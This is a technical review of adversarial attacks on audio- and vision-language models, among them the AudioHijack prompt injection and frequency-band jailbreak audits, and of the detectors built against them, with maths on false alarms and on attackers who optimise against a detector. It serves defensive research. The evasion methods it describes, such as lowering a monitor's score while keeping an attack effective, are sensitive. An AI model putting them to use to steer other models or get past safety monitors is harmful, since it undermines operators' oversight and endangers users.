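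A garbled transcript of clear speech is a useful warning, but a normal transcript is weak evidence that the audio is safe, because it may accurately record what a person would hear and still miss an attack. For example, *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) hides harmful requests in harmless speech, such as a question about the weather.

In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) processed audio with Whisper, a transcription model, before Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, answered. On jailbreaks built from conversations between several speakers, the share of unsafe answers fell from 42% to 3%. On AJailBench, a general set of audio jailbreaks, the share hardly changed (12.6% to 12.2%). On a third set, which included requests with harmful words spelled out letter by letter, it rose from 17% to 31%, possibly because transcription made some of the disguised requests easier for the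 model to understand.

### What AudioHijack did

Chen and colleagues presented AudioHijack, a prompt injection attack, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. The attacker needs the model's weights but does not know what the user will ask. The team tried to make models do six things: claim they cannot hear, refuse a normal request, state a falsehood, pass on a malicious link, adopt a persona or misuse a tool. Across all six, average success rates on 13 open models were 79% to 96%.

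Attacks on SpeechGPT succeeded least often, at rates of 15% to 42%. It represents sound with only 1,000 codes, while the two other models that rely on codes have more than 16,300 each, so an attacker has fewer ways to steer it. Mistral AI's Voxtral-Mini was also harder to hijack when the attack required two tools, one to list the user's calendar and one to email it to the attacker. It often asked the user to confirm the email, and the attack succeeded 59% of the time.

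The team then sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents.

| Outcome | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral-Mini | Mistral, Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a normal request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
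| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates overstate what an attacker would achieve from scratch, because the team sent only recordings that had already worked on a local model. The team could also work from models closely related to these agents, which Microsoft and Mistral publish. For Voxtral-Small, it used recordings made on Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. An operator who replaces only the language model may therefore remain exposed.

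Chen and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to both companies. They report no retest afterward, so their figures apply to the agents before any fix.

### Defences tested against AudioHijack

No defence existed for this attack, so Chen and colleagues adapted several from other fields. The simplest was a prompt that warned the model about hidden instructions and showed it one normal and one hijacked exchange. They tested it on Voxtral-Mini with attack recordings that weren't designed to overcome the warning. The attack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points, except for attacks that produced refusals or malicious links.

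Having the model check whether its answer matched the user's request flagged 28% of hijacked answers and 4% of normal ones. The check worked better on openly malicious answers, but it caught almost none of the attacks that made the model refuse or claim not to hear, since those answers still look like replies to the user. Lead author Meng Chen, quoted in Futurism's *The Quiet Place*, said that models have great difficulty distinguishing the user's intent from the attacker's.

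Another detector hid some of the audio tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of each possible next token before and after masking, the score is

$$D=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}+\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{P_i},$$

which is zero when masking makes no difference. As with modified copies of images, the change should be larger for altered inputs. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on how much the team masked. With the threshold set so that misses and false alarms were equally common, both rates were between 21% and 36%. Chen and colleagues suggest that models are so confident about the altered audio that masking has little effect.

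WaveGuard, a detector built for speech recognisers, distorts a recording and checks whether the transcript changes. An audio-language model produces an answer rather than a transcript, so the team compared the model's predictions instead. The AUROC was below 0.6 for each of four distortions, including filtering and resampling. They think the distortions leave the echo-like perturbation largely intact and that the predictions are too unstable to compare. Because the team did not compare transcripts, the result does not show how well WaveGuard would work with a separate speech recogniser.

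The best results came from the model's attention weights. For each attention calculation in each layer, the monitor takes the attention that the answer's tokens give to the audio and subtracts the attention they give to the user's request:

$$D_{\text{attn}}=W_{\text{audio}}-W_{\text{request}}.$$

A simple classifier trained on a condensed version of these differences caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. The monitor needs some of the answer's tokens, so it cannot run until the model starts to answer. An agent would have to hold back any tool call until the check finished.

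This monitor looks for something AudioHijack does deliberately, since the search for the perturbation rewards drawing attention to the audio. The team tested an attacker who knows this and seeks less attention. Attack success fell by at most 10 percentage points, but the monitor now caught only 69% of attacks, and the share of its flags that were correct fell to 90%. If the classifier, the clean recordings and the proportion of attacks had all stayed the same, that share would have fallen only to

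$$\frac{0.69}{0.69+0.93\,(1/0.98-1)}\approx97\%.$$

The larger drop suggests that the team retrained the classifier on the new attacks. If so, the classifier still missed almost a third of them.

An attacker could also stop rewarding attention, which lowered attack success by 1 to 14 points in separate tests on Voxtral-Mini. Attention to the altered audio still rose during the search, so the monitor might catch some of these attacks, but the team did not test it on them. Attention monitoring did poorly on optimised images in Li, Ren and Zhu's test.

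### Whether the attack depends on one frequency band

If a perturbation worked mainly through one band of frequencies, an operator could monitor that band or filter it out. In an October 2026 audit, *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues tested this idea on Qwen2-Audio with AdvWave-P, a white-box jailbreak that adds a small perturbation to a spoken request. Across 520 harmful requests, an automatic judge found that the model complied with 0.8% of the clean recordings and 76.7% of the altered ones. One researcher's check of a sample of the judge's decisions suggested that the true rate for altered recordings was nearer 87%.

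The team divided the perturbation into eight frequency bands, removed one at a time and added the rest back to the clean speech.

| Band removed from the perturbation | Share of the perturbation's energy | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0–344 Hz | 10% | 24% |
| 382–725 Hz | 9% | 17% |
| 764–1,117 Hz | 7% | 29% |
| 1,162–1,656 Hz | 10% | 14% |
| 1,722–2,455 Hz | 11% | 11% |
| 2,554–3,640 Hz | 15% | 7% |
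| 3,786–5,396 Hz | 15% | 9% |
| 5,613–8,000 Hz | 24% | 5% |

Removing any frequency band stopped most attacks, so the last row alone doesn't show that the attack works through the highest frequencies. The highest band also held the most energy, and energy alone predicted the ranking of the bands almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95. When the team redrew the bands to hold equal energy, the attack succeeded 7% to 16% of the time, depending on which band was removed.

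They also removed the same amount of energy from scattered frequencies. At the low end, this weakened the attack less than removing a solid block, so the pattern of removal matters as well as the amount. At the high end, both methods nearly stopped the attack. When the audio was split into 16 equal-energy bands, removing the narrow band from 7,520 to 7,960 Hz had the largest effect, leaving a success rate of 10%. This result is still unexplained, and the team had no matched comparison for it.

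An attacker who knows which frequency band a filter removes can probably use the others. In a small test with 20 requests, the team computed new perturbations confined to random sets of about half the frequencies. These perturbations succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% for unrestricted ones. Perturbations confined to one or two of the eight bands had much lower success rates, from 0% to 40%.

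A filter would also damage speech. The audit removed frequencies only from the perturbation, but a real filter would receive the perturbation and the voice mixed together. Removing everything below 344 Hz, for example, would remove the fundamental frequency of most voices. Chen, Kim and colleagues did not measure the effect on speech and do not recommend such a filter.

They also examined whether the bands that matter most to the attack are those that change the model's hidden states most. For each request and band, they fitted

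$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{removal stops the attack})=\alpha+\beta\log E+\gamma\,\Delta+u,$$

where $E$ is the band's energy, $\Delta$ is how far removing it moves the hidden states at the audio tokens, and $u$ allows for differences between requests. The coefficient $\gamma$ was positive throughout, rising from 0.63 at the projector's output to 0.93 at layer 30. Removing a band was therefore more likely to stop the attack if it also changed the hidden states a lot, even after allowing for energy.

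This correlation does not show that the attack acts through layer 30. The team tried to restore blocked attacks by copying hidden states from the fully altered recording, one layer at a time. This worked in most cases near the start of the language model and never at layers 18 to 30. But the test covered only 12 requests and could not detect effects that build up over several layers, so the cause remains unknown. An operator choosing a layer to monitor should compare detectors at different layers instead of relying on this correlation.

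### Telling an attack from ordinary noise

The same audit compared simple detectors on 50 requests. The table gives each detector's AUROC for separating altered recordings from clean ones and from harmless recordings with added noise or ordinary compression.

| Detector | Altered against clean | Altered against noisy or compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of energy at high frequencies | 0.92 | 0.64 |
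| Evenness of energy across frequencies | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Classifier trained on the spectrogram | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Classifier trained on layer 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A test set needs harmless recordings that are noisy or compressed. In the second row, a detector that looked perfect on clean speech was barely better than chance once such recordings were used. For this attack, using hidden states gave no measurable advantage over training a classifier on the spectrogram, which requires only the audio file.

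The layer-30 classifier also detected perturbations of half and twice the usual strength with an AUROC of 1.00, although those attacks succeeded only 32% and 40% of the time, respectively. It therefore detects this type of perturbation whether or not the attack works. The audit did not test these detectors on echo-like perturbations such as AudioHijack's, which may look quite different in a spectrogram.

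### Reading the audio encoder's output

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a dedicated detector of altered audio that uses only the encoder's output. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) calls defensive work in the field nascent. Related guards detect harmful content rather than tampering. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such guards. VoiceShield is a classifier built on Whisper, and OmniGuard classifies a model's internal vectors for text, images and sound.

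The closest evidence on monitoring an audio encoder's output comes from the audit's tests on the language model's first layers, which receive the encoder's vectors after projection. A detector that measured how unusual a recording's vectors were did no better than chance in those layers but was nearly perfect in deeper ones. A classifier trained on examples of the attack was perfect at every layer tested. This suggests that a monitor on the encoder's output may need to be trained on attack examples, but the test used only 50 requests and one kind of attack.

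Whisper sometimes produces fluent sentences from recordings that contain no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple classifier could predict these errors from the encoder's activations, with a stronger signal in deeper layers. The paper did not study attacks, but many audio-language models use Whisper's encoder, so its activations would be a sensible place to start looking for signs of altered audio.

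One attack should be especially visible there. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) computes a single perturbation that an attacker can add to many recordings. It aims for

$$E(x+\delta)\approx E(x_{\text{command}}),$$

so that the encoder's vectors for a harmless recording resemble those for a chosen spoken command. A monitor could compare incoming vectors with those of stored commands. If the model uses Whisper's encoder unchanged, the monitor could also run the rest of Whisper on the same vectors and compare the result with a transcript from an unrelated recogniser. Neither check appears to have a published test. Both might miss AudioHijack, which searches for a particular answer and does not need the encoder's output to resemble speech.

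### Reading hidden states

AEGIS uses the language model's hidden states to detect audio jailbreaks. Liao and colleagues found that successful audio jailbreaks could still be distinguished from harmless requests in the middle layers, even though the model showed almost no tendency to refuse. Wei and colleagues had found a similar pattern for images. AEGIS trains a small network on the last input token's hidden state, and when the network estimates a high risk, added components in later layers push the model towards refusing.

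Across six models and three sets of jailbreaks, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. The share was 2.6% when Liao and colleagues left the test set's attacks out of the training data. Refusals of harmless requests rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points. The risk score helps limit these refusals. On Qwen2-Audio, they rose by 5.3 points with the score and by 21.9 points when the added components acted on every input.

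The harmless requests were all synthetic speech, so the refusal figures are weak evidence about real meetings or noisy phone calls. The training data could also have taught the network to associate clean synthetic speech with safety. Liao and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about AEGIS, and their test sets contained jailbreaks but no injections like AudioHijack.

### ALMGuard adds a protective sound

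ALMGuard changes the audio without first deciding whether someone has tampered with it. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, add a fixed pattern to the spectrogram of every recording, tuned to make the model refuse harmful requests. To protect ordinary speech, they change only 48 of the 128 frequency bands, choosing those with the highest values of

$$s_f=\frac{g_f^{\text{refusal}}}{g_f^{\text{speech}}+\epsilon}.$$

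Here $g_f^{\text{refusal}}$ measures how strongly a change in band $f$ affects refusal, $g_f^{\text{speech}}$ measures its effect on speech recognition, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The formula identifies the bands where a defender can usefully add sound, which may differ from the bands where an attacker's perturbation takes effect.

The ALMGuard defence reduced the average success rate of the six attacks tested from 41.6% to 14.6%. The paper's abstract gives a lower average of 4.6% across four models, but that figure covers only AdvWave, an attack that adds an optimised sound to a harmful request. AdvWave succeeded 53.5% of the time without the defence. ALMGuard helped least against persuasive rewordings read aloud, whose success rate fell only from 41.2% to 36.0%.

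Random noise was sometimes almost as effective as ALMGuard. On Qwen2-Audio, noise cut the AdvWave attack's success rate from 86.4% to 3.7%, compared with 3.1% for ALMGuard. On LLaMA-Omni, the rate was 54.8% with noise and 2.9% with ALMGuard. But when Jin and colleagues recomputed the attack with ALMGuard's pattern in place, it succeeded on LLaMA-Omni about two-thirds of the time.

ALMGuard also worsens performance on harmless inputs. On Qwen2-Audio, it raised the word error rate from 6.9% to 8.7% and lowered the average answer quality score from 6.25 to 5.69 out of 10. When Liao and colleagues retrained ALMGuard on their own data, it did not lower the share of unsafe answers on any of their three test sets, and it raised refusals of harmless requests by 12 percentage points.

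### Refused requests and delay

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues compared the drawbacks of VoiceShield, which screens audio before the model receives it, with those of a safety instruction in the prompt. They used ten open models and 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests. None of the attacks used an optimised perturbation. The strongest attack, acoustic best-of-20, tried up to 20 spoken versions of each request with different voices, accents and emotions, and counted as a success if any version worked.

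| Measure | No defence | VoiceShield | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |
| Average attack success | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Jailbreak prompt read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request set in a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Acoustic best-of-20 | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |

VoiceShield stopped openly harmful speech but did almost nothing against repeated attempts in different voices. For every 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests, it stopped 8 more attacks and refused about 14 more harmless requests, while the prompt stopped 18 more attacks and refused 29 more harmless requests. Both defences therefore refused about 1.6 or 1.7 more harmless requests for each additional attack stopped, although Feng and colleagues describe VoiceShield as more precise. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, because the harmless requests in the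 test cover similar subjects to the harmful ones.

The safety prompt worked here, whereas the warning prompt failed against AudioHijack. Feng and colleagues' attacks mostly relied on the model understanding a harmful request and agreeing to it, which a safety instruction can discourage. An optimised perturbation acts more directly on what the model will say next, so an instruction may have less influence.

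VoiceShield took 0.136 seconds per request. For requests that every model rejected, it cut the average time from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds, because blocked requests never reached the model. For requests that every model answered, the average rose from 6.3 to 6.6 seconds. With the safety prompt, that average was 4.5 seconds, but it covered only the two requests that all ten models answered, compared with 23 without a defence. Two requests are too few to show that the prompt saves time.

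## Measuring false alarms and testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Papers report an AUROC for most of the detectors described so far, which averages the detector's catch rate over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. An operator can't use most of that range. Nearly all the images and recordings that reach an ordinary service are harmless, so a monitor that flags even 1% of them produces a great many false alarms. False-positive rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the range that AUROC averages over.

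### From an AUROC to a catch rate

An operator can still estimate the catch rate from an AUROC by assuming that harmless and malicious scores follow bell curves of equal width. Measure the scores in standard deviations, and let the harmless ones have mean 0 and the malicious ones mean $d$. The AUROC is the chance that a random malicious score exceeds a random harmless one. The difference between two such scores has mean $d$ and variance $1+1=2$, so

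$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad d=\sqrt2\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For an AUROC of 0.95, $d\approx1.414\times1.645\approx2.326$.

To flag only 1% of harmless inputs, the operator has to set the threshold 2.326 standard deviations above the harmless mean. For this detector, that is also the mean of the malicious scores, so the monitor catches 50% of attacks. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold rises to 3.090 and the catch rate falls to

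$$\Phi(2.326-3.090)=\Phi(-0.764)\approx22\%.$$

The table repeats the calculation for other detectors.

| AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 74% |

Results from Vashagh and Razavi-Far provide a check on the assumption. They give the AUROC and the catch rate at 5% false positives for seven versions of their response-profile detector, which compares an image with 70 general prompts. The formula predicts all seven catch rates to within 1.2 percentage points. For the full detector, which has an AUROC of 0.987, it predicts a catch rate of 93.4%, and they measured 92.9%. But the agreement at 5% doesn't show that the curves keep this shape for the highest-scoring thousandth of harmless inputs.

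Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently if their ROC curves have different shapes. Suppose one detector scores 90% of attacks above every harmless input and can't distinguish the other 10% from harmless inputs. Its AUROC is $0.9+0.1\times0.5=0.95$, and it catches about 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. A second detector scores 5% of harmless inputs, perhaps all the screenshots, above every attack, and the rest below every attack. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but it catches no attacks at the same false-positive rate. An operator needs the measured catch rate at a stated false-positive rate to know which kind of detector they have.

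### Ten malicious images in a million

Suppose a service receives a million images, 10 of them malicious, and runs the bell-curve detector with an AUROC of 0.95. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches 5 attacks and flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless images. If $\pi$ is the share of malicious inputs, $t$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

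$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.00001\times0.5}{0.00001\times0.5+0.99999\times0.01}\approx0.05\%,$$

or one in 2,000. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would work for 83 hours to find five attacks. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms and catches two attacks.

To catch half the attacks and have half its alarms be real, the monitor could raise only five false alarms per million inputs. Under the same assumption, this would require an AUROC of about 0.9991.

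The rate of ten malicious images in a million is an assumption, since nobody appears to have published the real rate. If one image in a thousand were malicious, the same detector would catch 500 attacks, and about 5% of its alarms would be real. The number of false alarms would hardly change, because it depends on the number of harmless images.

Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on what follows an alarm. Blocking 10,000 customers' photographs would be a serious fault, but sending them to a slower automatic check might take little computing time. MirrorCheck, which redraws an image from its caption, takes about 15 seconds per image in its full form. Running it on a million images would take about 4,200 hours, but running it on the 1% that a faster detector flagged would take about 42. The slower check can't catch the half of the attacks that the faster detector missed.

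### What published tests can measure

Zhong and colleagues tested DE-FIVE, which compares an image's encoder vectors with those of known attacks, on 25 harmless photographs and 300 images with hidden instructions. They paired each image with 20 questions, but DE-FIVE scores only the image, so the test has 25 independent harmless cases, not 500. A single false alarm would give a false-positive rate of 4%, equivalent to 40,000 false alarms per million harmless images. The test is too small to measure a rate of 1% or 0.1%.

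Even a perfect result on 25 images would leave a lot of doubt. If the true false-positive rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent images is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is

$$f=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}\quad\text{for large }n.$$

If a detector flags none of 25 harmless images, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. With 200 harmless images, the number in DE-FIVE's jailbreak test, that limit falls to 1.5%. In one configuration, SALLIE, which compares hidden states with stored examples, flagged none of 460 harmless images, but its false alarm rate could still be 0.65%, or 6,500 false alarms per million harmless images. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless images and no false alarms.

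Accuracy can mislead in the same way as AUROC, because test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that estimates how likely an input is to produce harmful behaviour. On equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, it was 97.2% accurate at its default threshold, missing 3.3% of the harmful inputs and flagging 2.4% of the harmless ones. If only ten inputs in a million were harmful, the detector would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 24,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold gave no false alarms in the test but missed 6.3% of the harmful inputs. A looser one caught every harmful input but flagged 9.1% of the harmless ones.

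The share of alarms that are correct depends even more on the mix. The attention monitor for altered audio caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. If half the recordings in that test were altered, its false-positive rate was

$$0.93\times\left(\frac{1}{0.98}-1\right)\approx1.9\%.$$

If ten recordings in a million were altered, the same monitor would catch nine and raise 19,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that were correct would fall from 98% to 0.05%.

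### What a sound test needs

A test that can support a decision to deploy a detector needs:

- several thousand different harmless inputs, from the service's own traffic where privacy rules allow it
- harmless images that resemble attacks, such as heavily compressed or noisy photographs, scans, and screenshots with banners and small print
- for audio, accented speech, telephone calls, room echo, music and several people talking at once
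- attack types that played no part in building or tuning the detector
- altered inputs that do not steer the model, which show whether the detector responds to attacks or to any tampering
- results on more than one model
- a threshold chosen on one set of inputs, with the catch rate and false-positive rate measured on another

The harmless examples in a test are often too easy. All the harmless images in DE-FIVE's tests came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of objects, so the tests didn't measure false alarms on screenshots or scanned forms. In the audio audit, a detector that had looked perfect failed when noisy and compressed harmless recordings were added to the test.

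Harmless requests can also look suspicious because of their subject. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, then tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, like a shopkeeper's question about how shoplifters work. SelfDefend, which uses a second language model as a judge, flagged 4% of the ordinary prompts and 55% of the dangerous-sounding ones. For HSF, a hidden-state classifier, the rate rose from 5% to 32%.

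The false-alarm rate of HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in the hidden states, rose only from 5% to 6% on these typed prompts. But it flagged 23% of similar requests with images on LLaVA and 12% on Qwen-VL. JailGuard, which compares the answers to modified copies of an input, flagged 45% and 24%. MTK, the detector that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose, flagged 1% and 7%, but it had an advantage because its stored harmless examples included some from the same benchmark.

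A detector's false-positive rate on new inputs can differ widely from the rate its threshold was set to give. In one set of tests, thresholds chosen on 200 harmless prompts to give 5% false positives gave rates from 3% to 9% on 500 new prompts. The problem is much worse at a target of 0.1%, because with 1,000 harmless inputs, a single unusual one determines the threshold. An operator should therefore collect at least 10,000 harmless inputs to set it.

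Detectors can fail just as badly on unfamiliar attacks. *GradSafe-Adapt*, a version of a gradient-based text detector for models that take images, had the following AUROCs on LLaVA in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025):

| Attack | MML | HADES | JOOD | VAJM | UMK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.06 |

An AUROC of 0.06 is far worse than guessing, because it means the detector almost always scored UMK attacks as safer than harmless inputs. Reversing the score would fix the problem for UMK but ruin the detector for the other four attacks. A developer who tested only on MML would have reported a perfect detector, and someone who saw only the average of 0.73 would miss the near-total failure on UMK.

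Testing on a second model matters for the same reason, as SALLIE's uneven results showed.

### What changes when the attacker knows the detector

All these tests use attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector also tries to keep its score low. Many detectors, including DE-FIVE and the response-profile detector, make this possible because they are differentiable, meaning that their scores change smoothly as pixel values change. An attacker who has the weights of such a detector can compute how each pixel affects its score, just as they compute how each pixel affects the model's answer, and then optimise the image against both.

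The attacker now needs a perturbation $\delta$ that meets three conditions:

$$L(x+\delta)\le c,\qquad s(x+\delta)<\tau,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

An attacker who knows the detector has to keep the loss $L$ low enough for the attack to work (at most $c$), the detector's score $s$ below its threshold $\tau$, and the change within the size limit $\varepsilon$. The condition on $s$ can only rule attacks out, so evading the detector may force the attacker to accept weaker control over the answer (a higher $c$) or a more visible change (a higher $\varepsilon$).

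Evading the detector may add almost no difficulty to the attack. A 336-by-336-pixel image has 338,688 values to adjust, and the detector adds only one condition to the two the attack must already meet, so many perturbations may satisfy all three. Evasion should be harder when the detector measures something the attack needs. Even then, the added difficulty can be modest, as it was for attackers who tried to evade the attention monitor for audio.

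In a fair test, the testers therefore report the detector's catch rate together with the attack's success rate and the size of the change to the input. Missing many evasive images matters less if those images no longer steer the model, and a high catch rate is weaker evidence that the detector works if the testers made little effort to evade it.

### The record from image classifiers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors for image classifiers and found that an attacker could evade each one by targeting it specifically. Evading one of the detectors made the average change to images of handwritten digits only about 10% larger, and the change to small colour photographs less than 5% larger.

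Carlini and Wagner classified attackers by how much they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of it, a limited-knowledge attacker knows its design and how it was trained but not its weights, and a perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything. When Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, six of the ten detectors they tested did significantly worse than their developers had believed, even against a zero-knowledge attacker, the easiest case for a detector. Most published AUROCs for multimodal models measure detection only in this case.

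*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) explains why such claims deserve suspicion. Suppose a classifier with a built-in detector labels a clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance $\varepsilon$. Tramèr proved that it can be used to build a classifier that never rejects an image and still gives the right label for changes up to $\varepsilon/2$.

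The construction is short. An attacker moves a clean image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ and produces $\hat x$. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the new classifier searches every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts. Such an image must exist, because $x$ itself is in that region. Whatever image $x'$ the search finds satisfies

$$\|x-x'\|\le\|x-\hat x\|+\|\hat x-x'\|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon,$$

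so it lies within the range where the detector never accepts an image with a wrong label. The new classifier can safely return that label.

The search would take far too long to run, so the result does not give anyone a practical classifier, but it can help readers judge whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. Researchers have worked hard on classifiers that resist perturbations, with limited success, and know of no way to make them much more robust by spending more computation on each image. A detector with very strong results would therefore imply a breakthrough in robust classification, which looks like the harder problem.

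Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. In one case, the classifier made errors on 5% of clean images, and its detector missed 19% of attacks and flagged 20% of clean images. Even if none of these errors overlapped, the system would handle

$$100\%-5\%-19\%-20\%=56\%$$

of images correctly. By the theorem, a classifier could then reach 56% against changes half as large, where the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10%. That detector's developers had tested it against detector-aware attacks, so Tramèr concluded that those attacks were probably too weak. A detector-aware test can be as misleading as an ordinary one if the attacker in it doesn't try hard enough.

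Tramèr's survey left out detectors whose only reported result was an AUROC, because that number gives no useful bound on how often a system fails. Tramèr's theorem doesn't transfer directly to hidden instructions, because it concerns images with one correct label, and a hidden instruction can change the tone of a model's answer without changing the image's label.

Later work on language models shows the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that four earlier detectors, including HiddenDetect, missed most or all of the detector-aware text attacks against them.

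### Detector-aware results on newer detectors

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their response-profile detector on attacks designed to evade it. The table gives AUROCs on two sets of small photographs. The ordinary figures come from the same three attacks on the same type of encoder, with no attempt to evade the detector.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, detector-aware | STL-10, ordinary | STL-10, detector-aware |
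|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.989 | 0.824 | 0.980 | 0.860 |
| CW | 0.996 | 0.786 | 0.982 | 0.814 |
| Flow | 0.999 | 0.769 | 0.995 | 0.841 |
| Average | 0.995 | 0.793 | 0.986 | 0.838 |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that the detector retains substantial power to tell attacks from clean images. That is a fair description of the ranking. Four simpler detectors did worse under attacks aimed at them, with average AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.75. For an operator, though, the loss is much larger than it appears from the AUROCs. By the bell-curve formula, the catch rate at 1% false positives falls from about 90% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and from about 78% to 18% on STL-10.

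Their results show that detection became much harder, but they give no success rates for the evasive images and do not say whether the changes became easier to see. Some of those images may have failed to fool CLIP, and catching those would have been of little use. Zhong and colleagues did not test DE-FIVE against an attacker who knows the detector.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues measured more directly how much more visible an attack must become to evade a detector. Their detector decides whether to refuse a request, add examples of safe behaviour to the prompt or let the request through. On Qwen3-VL-8B, image attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time without this defence and 25.6% with it. When attackers also tried to lower the detector's score, they succeeded more often if they could make larger changes to the image.

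| Allowed change, on the paper's scale | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16, with a hardened detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.6% | 32.2% | 38.2% | 43.7% | 46.8% | 40.8% |

At the largest change, the attackers regained about two-thirds of what they had lost to the defence, and hardening the detector reversed some of that gain. These attackers did not have the detector's weights, so the figures may understate what a better-informed attacker could do.

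At each layer, MTK ranks stored harmless and harmful prompts by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's, and checks whether the closest harmless ones keep a normal rank. Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker has no exact gradient to follow and must use an approximation. In tests on Llama 2, the attack setting that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues chose for their main comparison jailbroke the model in 72% of attempts, and MTK caught 76%. When another attack gave evasion the most weight, MTK caught only 29%, but the attack jailbroke the model in just 21% of attempts.

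To estimate how often an attack both works and escapes, they multiply the two rates:

$$0.72\times(1-0.76)\approx17\%.$$

This is correct only if MTK catches successful and failed attacks equally often. If it mostly caught the failures, as many as 24% of attempts could have succeeded undetected. The attacks also used text, which is harder to optimise than images. An attacker who can adjust hundreds of thousands of pixel values might do better against the version of MTK for vision-language models. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not test that version in this way.

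### Attackers who do not have the weights

One argument for running an imperfect detector is that many attackers can't optimize their attacks against it. Someone who posts an altered picture on a web page may not know which detector a service uses, or whether it uses one. For that attacker, the relevant results come from ordinary tests, in which the attacks weren't designed to evade the detector, and catching half or even a fifth of such images is better than catching none.

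The argument is weaker for attackers who can query the service. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers who knew how each defence worked but lacked its weights. With at most ten rounds of queries, they succeeded about 92% of the time on average. They used visible pop-ups on web pages, so the figure doesn't measure evasion by perturbation. Their feedback could include the defence's own explanations, which suggests an easy precaution for operators: not telling users why the monitor flagged an input or how high the input scored.

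If a detector is built on a public encoder, an attacker can download the encoder and needs to guess only what the operator added to it. The operator should therefore test the detector as though the attacker had most of its weights.

### The cost of repeated attempts

A detector can also deter repeated attempts, but only if an alarm has consequences for the attacker. If it catches each attempt with probability 0.5 and the attacker can keep trying, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts gets past it is $1-0.5^{10}\approx99.9\%$.

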